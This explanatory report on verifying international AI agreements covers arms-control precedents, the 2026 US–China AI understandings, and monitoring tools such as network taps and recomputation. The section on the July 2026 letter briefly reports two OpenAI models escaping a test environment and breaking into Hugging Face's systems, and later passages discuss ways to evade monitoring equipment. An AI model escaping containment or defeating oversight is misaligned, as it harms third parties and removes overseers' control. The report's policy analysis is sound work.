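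Helsinki and the agreements that followed it are better evidence of monitoring growing stronger than the missile treaties are, because the same states kept tightening the same rules. But the Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, and the Soviet Union did not accept inspections, the main improvement, until Gorbachev was in power. Negotiators could build on the Helsinki text, but the change of leadership in Moscow made inspections possible.

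The rules also failed in February 2022, when Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the Ukrainian border and Russia did not reply. States had last updated the document in 2011. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that other parts of Europe's arms control had also collapsed, including the treaties on conventional forces and observation flights.

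### What if states had waited?

Signed treaties are a biased sample, because failed talks leave no treaty to study and governments choose limits they expect to meet. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that stops rehearsing and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. SALT I mostly froze missile launchers at existing levels, and SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985. Good compliance with such limits is little evidence that states would comply with harder ones under weak monitoring.

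The naval treaties of the 1920s required more, and the results were mixed. Coe and Vaynman count them as a success because spies could reliably track how many large ships each country built. Downs and colleagues emphasise that countries cheated on the size of their ships. A Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000.

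States often sign weak agreements because relations are too poor for inspections, so it is also hard to tell what effect those agreements have on later monitoring. If monitoring stays weak, the poor relations may be the reason. If it improves after relations do, the states might have agreed to inspections even without the weak agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for intermediate-range missiles, which no weaker treaty had covered.

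We can't observe what would have happened if the same states had waited for stronger verification instead of signing a weak agreement first. The closest comparison comes from 1971, when states decided to deal with biological and chemical weapons separately. They banned biological weapons at once, without inspectors, and kept negotiating on chemical weapons until they had a treaty with a full inspection system in 1993. Waiting seems to have produced the better treaty, but chemical factories are also easier to recognise than biological ones. During those two decades, states could also legally go on making and stockpiling chemical weapons.

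A simple calculation shows what the missing comparison would have to measure. Let a weak treaty be worth *v* a year and a strong one *V*. Without a weak treaty, the chance of getting a strong one in any year is *q*, so the average wait is 1/*q* years. With a weak treaty in place the chance is *r*, and the wait is 1/*r*. If lock-in makes *r* smaller than *q*, signing early yields *v* during a longer wait, while holding out yields nothing at first but brings *V* sooner. Counting later years the same as earlier ones, signing early is better when

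v / r > V × (1/r − 1/q), or v / V > 1 − r / q.

If a weak treaty halves the yearly chance of a strong one, signing it makes sense only if it is worth more than half as much as the strong one. If it does not reduce that chance, any positive value is enough to justify signing it.

For the 1963 test ban, *v* was substantial, since stopping fallout was a large benefit in itself. For the biological convention, *v* was much smaller in the early years, because the convention did not stop the Soviet programme. But while Moscow was refusing inspectors almost everywhere, *q* was close to zero with or without a treaty, so signing early gave up little. Lock-in could do more harm from the late 1980s, when Moscow began to accept inspections and a strong biological treaty became at least possible.

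## The US–China understandings on AI in 2026

Between May and November 2026, the presidents of the United States and China met three times. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to the American treasury secretary, the presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. These understandings are not treaties and do not limit how either country develops AI. Neither government has announced a way to verify that the other is keeping to them.

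### The nuclear statement of 2024

The two countries had made one similar promise before. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but both governments reported the statement in their public accounts of the meeting.

The promise required little sacrifice, because the United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop" for such decisions, and few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. The gain from cheating, *G* in the deterrence formula, was therefore probably small, as it was for the Moscow Treaty of 2002.

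A government that fears a surprise attack could want a system that retaliates even if its leaders are dead. The Soviet Union put such a system, the partly automatic Perimeter, into service in the mid-1980s. The Western public learned of it only in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a machine gives the order to launch.

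### From Beijing to Washington

The Beijing summit of May 13 to 15, 2026, left almost no public record on AI, so outsiders cannot tell what specifically, if anything, the presidents agreed on. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) does not mention it either, although it lists eight fields for more exchanges, including military relations and public health. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) nevertheless says the summit helped bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

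Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on September 20 for the first talks. They mainly discussed trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held separate AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

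Xi then visited Washington, and this time both governments published statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The statements match almost word for word, and each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. But the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

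SI, or "super intelligence", is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement did not use it. The difference may only be branding, but it could cause trouble because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who read the term in that sense in the American text could conclude that an accident with an ordinary model did not need reporting.

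Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. The channel is closer to an agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war than to the Cold War hotline, to which some people compared it. The 1971 agreement listed the events that required a warning, such as an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published such a list for AI.

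In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, also says that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. A week after the speech, the round was still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The official Chinese account of the presidents' meeting on November 19 mentions no separate AI session. None of these public accounts mentions verification.

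### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The evidence for the November understanding is one American official's description. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

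The broad version of the promise could restrict drones that pick their own targets and ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles. The narrow version might allow both, as long as a person had ordered the operation.

The Chinese account supports neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article reports no agreement on AI and does not mention military decisions. Trump and Xi also issued a joint declaration with President Putin that day, but none of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) concerns AI. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of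 military AI* (2026).

Xi may have agreed in private to what Bessent described. China had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons, and Bessent had little reason to invent a promise that China could deny. But China has not publicly acknowledged the promise, so it could easily say later that it never made one.

Even an agreed text would need to define "involved". Suppose an officer has to approve every target an AI system selects, and approves 300 in a ten-hour shift, or one every two minutes. A human is involved in every decision, but perhaps not in a way that would catch many mistakes. A foreign government watching the strikes could not tell how long the officer had for each target, or whether an officer was involved at all.

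| Understanding | Public text | Do the two accounts match? | What would break it | Could the other side tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | A sentence in each government's account | Yes | Letting a machine decide to launch | Almost certainly not, without an informant |
| AI at the Beijing summit, May 2026 | None on AI in either official summary | Nothing to compare | Unknown | No |
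| AI dialogue, September 2026 | A short passage from each government | Nearly, apart from "SI" and the date | Refusing to meet | Yes |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A sentence from each government | Nearly, apart from "SI" | Hiding a serious incident, once "serious" has a meaning | Sometimes, if the effects cross the border |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | None | No | Unclear, since Bessent gave two versions | Very rarely |

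### What a silent channel would mean

The incident channel is the most practical of these steps, and governments could partly check each other's compliance with it. If an AI system in one country attacks computers in another, the victims have evidence of the attack, although they may struggle to prove where it came from. Fallout gave other countries similar evidence of nuclear tests under the 1963 test ban. Neither country would have such evidence of an accident that stayed inside the other's laboratories.

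Silence on the channel is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a serious incident happens in the other country in a given year, and that its government would report such an incident 60 percent of the time. If no report comes, the chance that an incident happened anyway is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

If the government would report only 10 percent of the time, the figure is 47 percent, so the other side learns almost nothing from a quiet year. These numbers are invented, but they show why a record of honest reports about small incidents would be valuable. With that record, each side would have some basis for estimating how much the other leaves out.

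### The argument over the talks

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to have a modest exchange of technical practice while they continue to compete. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. The best argument for this approach is that it requires very little trust. If Chinese researchers share a test for whether a model can help make a weapon, American researchers can run it on their own models and see whether it is useful. Neither side has to believe the other's results. Such work could also produce common methods before any treaty needs them, as the seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts did for the nuclear test ban.

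Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The weakness of this approach is that exchanging tests, even excellent ones, does not stop two governments from racing to build systems that fail them.

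Others want the two countries to negotiate limits. In October 2025, a public statement whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Supporters can argue that neither country will stop alone, so only a joint agreement could remove the fear of falling behind. They also have a good argument for starting soon, because monitoring will get harder if dangerous models come to need less compute.

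The immediate obstacle to limiting AI development is that Washington has not agreed even to discuss slowing down. With little verification in place, a limit would also be a much riskier promise than an exchange of tests, because a country could gain enormously by secretly breaking it.

Those who favour pressure expect China to use the talks to buy time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Beijing's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". China's trade record provides some evidence for this. China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. A former Chinese official told the same outlet that Beijing had learned to fulfil its promises step by step, which keeps some leverage in case Washington hardens its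 position.

Outsiders can count soybeans but have no comparable way to check what happens inside an AI laboratory. A government that keeps only part of a measurable promise may keep even less of one that nobody can check. Export controls on chips avoid this problem because the United States can impose them without trusting China. Bessent, who shares some of this view, told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

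But pressure can also damage later monitoring. Bessent reported that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, as China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If that industry catches up, foreign governments will no longer be able to track China's chips through American and allied suppliers, and an agreement based on counting chips would depend much more on Chinese declarations or on inspectors. Chinese officials can also point out that a new US rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

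### Beijing's terms

China has publicly supported the talks, with conditions. On September 28, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue them as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further in October, calling for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

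The best argument for these terms is that two countries cannot settle the matter alone. Other states will build or copy advanced models, and they are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Reciprocity also matters for verification. China has less access to advanced chips, so a limit that froze both countries at their present level could preserve an American lead, and inspections might reveal the size of that lead. China would have good reason to resist both the limit and the inspections.

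However, the conditions are vague enough to justify almost any refusal. None of these statements explains what reciprocity would require or mentions inspection. Making the UN the main channel could also slow progress, since UN bodies often work by consensus, as do the biological weapons talks. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major disruptions to the relationship. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore end the AI talks, regardless of what they had achieved.

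### What later monitoring could build on

The September agreement at least gave the dialogue a name, a subject and a date for its next meeting. If officials keep meeting, they could turn the exchange of testing methods into common procedures. A delay this autumn would not prove that the effort had failed. Even the Board of Trade, which the two countries created in May to deal with easier subjects, did not hold its first meeting until November 13, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

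The channel could become useful with little effort. The operators of the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour, so each side knew that the link worked. Officials could test the AI channel in the same way and also rehearse with invented incidents. The rehearsals would quickly show whether they understood "serious" in the same way.

The most basic gap is the lack of shared definitions. The AI understandings set no numerical thresholds, whereas even the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which was not legally binding, set a troop threshold for announcing military exercises. They also do not set up a body to handle complaints, commit either side to discuss verification later, or require either side to declare its data centres or training runs. By the standard of Bolivia v. Chile, an agreement to "exchange views" probably does not even create a legal duty to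 negotiate.

The dialogue also grew out of trade talks. This helps because Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention. But the trade truce between the two countries expires on January 10, 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could stop too, much as Iran cut back inspections after losing sanctions relief.

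## Can AI verification tools mature in time?

Governments could check some AI agreements today with satellites, informants and inspectors. These methods can find large data centres and count the chips inside, but reveal little about what the chips are computing. Engineers are developing tools that would show this without exposing company or military secrets. As of late 2026, those tools are still designs and early prototypes, while AI is improving very quickly.

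Baker and colleagues say monitors have two jobs: checking that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and making sure that nobody is hiding others. Most of the new tools help only with the first job.

### What outsiders can see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Those that need the least are also closest to being ready. A country can use its own satellites and intelligence with little or no help from the country it suspects. It needs that country's permission to send inspectors, and agreed rules about the chips themselves before it can use monitoring hardware.

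Satellites can photograph a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared sensors can detect its waste heat. Electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants US intelligence agencies to combine such images with reports from informants, intercepted communications and records of chip sales. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

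As Koopmanschap and Barten found, satellites may miss sites that draw less than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for recent hardware. In a month, or about 2.6 million seconds, such a site could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

A site this size could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. Satellites are therefore much more useful for monitoring a high limit than a low one.

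### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as a country let them in. A chip count sets an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done, and inspectors can compare it with sales records to look for missing chips. The count does not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could fill some of this gap. They need little preparation, and a large training run involves many people. But Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of these methods unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden until one of its directors defected.

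IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. A shutdown is fairly easy to check, since idle chips use much less power. It is much harder to check a rule that lets a company serve customers but not train a more powerful model. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

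### Rerunning a sample of the work

The most detailed plan for looking inside a data centre uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable. Cankaya explains how two hostile governments could use them in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The taps compute hashes, which are short codes derived from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.

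Suppose a Chinese company declares that a group of its chips spent an afternoon answering customers' questions with an approved model. An American verifier could check this in five steps:

1. The company enters the job in a manifest, a log of what its chips did and which data belong to each job.
2. While the job runs, taps on the cables leaving the group of chips compute hashes of the traffic. Both sides receive the hashes, but only the company keeps the data.
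3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the company has to produce the data behind them.
4. The data go into a sealed room inside the company's own data centre. It holds at least three sets of computers: one that the company trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each set confirms that the data match the hashes and reruns the job as declared.
5. The computers check whether the job followed the rules and compare their verdicts. If they agree, they release a very short result.

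The company cannot rewrite its records afterwards, because the verifier already holds the hashes. If the company cannot produce the matching data, it fails the check outright. If the rerun produces a different result, the declaration may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. The company also gets a copy of everything the verifier's equipment sends out, so it can confirm that no secrets are leaving.

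The plan needs several sets of computers because neither government would trust a chip that the other could have tampered with. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting warheads. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

Exact reruns are also difficult. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them, and the same model can give slightly different answers on different chips. Cankaya has reproduced a small model's results exactly by imitating the original chip's rounding in software. The method requires the operator to record details such as the chip type and how many requests it processed together. The software is only a proof of concept and is not yet efficient.

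Judging whether a computing job followed the rules can be harder than rerunning it. Computers can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya suggests giving that task to AI inspectors. In an early demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, an AI system analyzed records of power use, memory and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one.

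### How many checks are enough

Random samples can be small. If a share *p* of the recorded jobs breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This assumes that checking a forbidden job always exposes it. The table gives the largest share of violations that could remain, with 95 percent confidence, if no check finds one.

| Jobs checked | Largest remaining share of violations |
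|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

These figures barely depend on how many jobs the data centre runs, so checking a large company takes about as many samples as checking a small one. But a small share of a large company's work can be a lot of computing. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 0.03 percent is the work of 60 chips. If the verifier made 10,000 clean checks a day for a month, that share would fall to about 0.001 percent, or the work of two chips.

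Repeated checks are useful because the verifier chooses each sample at random, after the company has committed to its records. But they help only if the taps capture everything. If a company sends data past the taps, or runs the forbidden job in a secret building, rerunning more of the recorded jobs will not expose it.

A large number of checks also produces false alarms. If technical faults make one check in 10,000 fail when nobody has cheated, a verifier who makes 10,000 checks a day will get about one false alarm a day. Cankaya therefore wants engineers to identify the typical faults before anyone relies on the system, and wants the parties to agree on how to investigate a mismatch. American and Soviet officials had no such agreement when they argued for years over whether high yield estimates meant cheating.

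### What engineers have built

In April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues published a design for a tap at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). They expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts.

They had tested the design only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits of traffic a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other engineers have built similar equipment that works at that speed, so reaching it is probably an ordinary engineering problem. Security is harder. The authors think the largest remaining weakness is that an operator could hide information in a model's ordinary outputs. Exact reruns would remove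 most of that weakness.

Two companies are now testing verification tools on real AI hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment attached to racks of H100 chips. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo's account gives no results from either project. Even good results on a few racks would not show how well the equipment works across 200,000 chips.

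Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware being monitored, and ideally less than 1 percent. IFP says that a rack-scale AI system can cost more than $3 million. For a $3 million system, the equipment would have to cost less than $300,000, and ideally less than $30,000. Nobody has yet paid for a full installation that would test these targets.

American and Chinese researchers were similarly cautious in November. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the available mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing. They also want engineers to develop the mechanisms in ways that both countries can trust.

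### Chips that report on themselves

Chipmakers could build monitoring into their chips. Some security features that could help are already common, such as secure boot, which can stop a chip from starting unapproved software. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually reveal more about a chip's use than any other method.

These features are further from ready than taps, because each country would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Researchers have shown that someone in the factory can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Operators might also have to replace many of the chips they already own, and new AI hardware takes years to develop and produce. By contrast, engineers could add taps to existing data centres.

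Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the sealed room. They let a company prove mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, it could prove that an approved model produced a certain answer while keeping both the model and the customer's question secret.

The main problem is computing time. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) over 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. The same chip could run the pass itself in well under a second.

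Proving only a sample of requests takes less computing. One chip could produce about 108 such proofs a day, so 100 chips could produce almost 11,000. Cankaya calculates that in a fleet of 200,000 chips, that many proofs would be enough to rule out violations in more than 0.028 percent of requests. For a model 100 times larger, the same guarantee would take about 1,000 chips, or 0.5 percent of the fleet, if the computing needed keeps growing with model size as it has in tests so far.

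Existing zero-knowledge proof systems also prove a slightly simplified version of the calculation, because they work with whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals. Cankaya treats these proofs as a backup plan until researchers solve such problems.

### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

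The letter's main concern was AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. It appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The letter, quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this view as a growing consensus among American AI developers. If they are right, verification would help companies as well as governments by letting each see that its rivals had slowed down too.

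It is unclear whether any new money has followed. IFP responded with proposals including a research consortium, prize competitions and a demonstration data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It also wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year, though only part of that would go to verification. IFP says that even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. Many of them lack hardware to experiment on, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars.

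IFP's model for a government research programme is Project Vela, the American effort that improved seismology in the 1960s. Spending on AI verification could likewise be useful whatever negotiators decide, because companies could use the tools to prove to customers or regulators how they handle data.

### How long is "a few years"?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of when AI verification tools could be ready. It concludes that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could "within a few years" if they made a serious effort; its summary of findings allows five years. Governments would have to install special monitoring hardware and set up a jointly checked data centre to analyse the evidence privately. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to verify.

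Those years count from the start of a serious effort, and a field of about 50 people is hardly that. If governments began a serious effort in 2027 and needed five years, the tools would be ready in 2032. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, made a simple forecast that more than 99 percent of AI research tasks could be automated by 2032.

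METR also tracks the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend lasted for three years, there would be

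36 / 3.6 = 10 doublings, or a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The best public models could then handle 27-hour tasks. Multiplying that by 1,024 gives almost 14 years of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. With the older estimate of seven months, which IFP uses, the factor over three years is only about 35.

Neither figure measures how difficult verification will be. A tap computes hashes the same way whether the model behind it can work for an hour or a year, so it does not have to become 1,024 times better to keep up. Faster progress makes an agreement urgent sooner and could give attackers better ways to defeat monitoring equipment. It also changes how much computing a dangerous model needs, which directly affects the rules monitors must enforce.

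### A limit that has to keep falling

Many proposals use a compute threshold as a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might ideally require developers to show that a system is safe, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write that rule.

The proxy gets worse as developers learn to do more with the same hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that AI training becomes about six times as efficient each year. To keep models below a fixed level of ability, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would therefore have to fall after two years to

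10²⁴ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²² operations.

The next table shows how quickly 1,000 chips could use up the permitted amount, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Years after signing | Limit needed (operations) | Time for 1,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 29 days |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5 days |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²² | 19 hours |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 hours |

After two years, 27 chips could reach the limit in a month. Monitors would have to look for clusters that fit in an ordinary office building and inspect many universities and small companies. If the parties left the limit at 10²⁴, monitoring would be easier, but the rule would permit much more capable models each year.

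The sixfold figure is an estimate across many models, and the gains may be smaller for small training runs than for large ones. But there is some supporting evidence from a leading company. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI, and a rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would have missed them.

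Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used to train these models had typically been too high. Outsiders would probably find a foreign government's secret project even harder to assess than an American company that publishes a lot about its models. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting it would slow developers even if the threshold went out of date.

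Training limits also miss improvements made after training. Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities by using more computing time on each answer. An agreement would therefore need rules for how companies run models as well as how they train them. Taps and recomputation could help check both. They would work on small jobs as well as large ones, so as the limits fall, the main added difficulty is finding undeclared clusters.

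Harack and colleagues had already allowed for much of this by assuming that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could spread a training run across many small data centres. Their estimate of a few years therefore does not depend on slow progress in AI, but monitors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

### What could make up for immature tools

Inspections are the most practical substitute. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments are willing. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count chips and interview staff while engineers finished the taps. An early agreement is well used this way because better equipment is much easier to introduce at places inspectors can already enter, as the IAEA did with swipe samples.

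Inspections are a weaker substitute for tools that show what chips compute. To check a training run directly, an inspector might have to see the model, its code and its data, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Governments may accept such access in an emergency, but probably not routinely.

Monitors can also rely on the size of the largest projects. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many staff, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. Even if small clusters can later train dangerous models, the most capable models will probably appear first in the largest clusters, because more efficient training methods also help companies with more chips. Watching only large sites could therefore give governments some warning, but it could not stop others from using smaller clusters to catch up.

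AI could speed up this research. In one experiment that IFP describes, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. AI systems could write monitoring software, search it for flaws and design new tests, which would be especially valuable in a field with so few people.

Building hardware, installing it and winning a rival's trust would still take time. Chinese engineers would have good reason to doubt a device that an American AI system had designed, and they would want to test it themselves. The same AI systems would help people look for ways around the monitoring. People could practice those methods in secret on copies of the equipment.

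An agreement might also slow AI progress, giving engineers more time to develop verification tools. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a set capability level. If pacing worked, the trends measured by METR and by Ho and colleagues would no longer be a good guide to future progress.

This reply is partly circular, because a limit slows a rival only if the rival obeys it, and the tools for checking that are the ones still missing. A temporary limit that inspectors could enforce with crude checks, such as keeping certain large clusters switched off, would avoid the problem but cost much more. IFP prefers a narrower kind of pacing, which would move computing away from the riskiest automated research and towards safety work or serving customers. This would be cheaper, but monitors would have to know what the chips were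 being used for.

### Better monitoring can reveal more secrets

Daley argues that stronger monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. The data that reveal a forbidden training run can also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military. Even simple compliance reports, collected over a long period, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, and analyse them again years later with better AI.

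Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. A government that fears exposure restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of exposure. AI speeds up the loop because it helps monitors both detect violations and learn things they were not supposed to.

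Arms control offers some support for this argument, since both Soviet and American agencies resisted inspections that might expose their own secrets. But the loop is not inevitable, because the missile sensor that American engineers designed for the INF Treaty made inspections both more accurate and easier to accept.

Cankaya's system aims for the same combination, since the verifier receives only hashes and short verdicts, but the number of hashes could indicate how busy a data centre is unless the designers disguised it. Such a system needs what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected country can confirm what monitors collected. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks. Daley considers it still conjecture that anyone could do this across a whole monitoring system against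 a hostile government.

Daley wants American and Chinese specialists to test possible verification systems together before their governments fix their positions. They would measure what each system detects, how quickly it gives warning and what else it reveals. A trusted panel would keep the details of successful attacks on the systems secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were. Opponents could still object to an agreement, but they would find it harder to invent new technical doubts whenever negotiators came close to one.

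The Group of Scientific Experts spent about twenty years doing something similar for nuclear testing. An AI version would have to work in much shorter rounds. It could begin by running artificial jobs on a few racks of chips, so that there would be no real models or customer data for either side to steal.

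## AI agreements designed to add verification in stages

The tools that could show what AI chips are computing may take years to build, so anyone drafting an AI agreement has to decide what governments should accept when they sign and what can wait. Some proposals start with a strict ban and rely on inspectors until better tools arrive, while others start with exchanges of information and add limits later.

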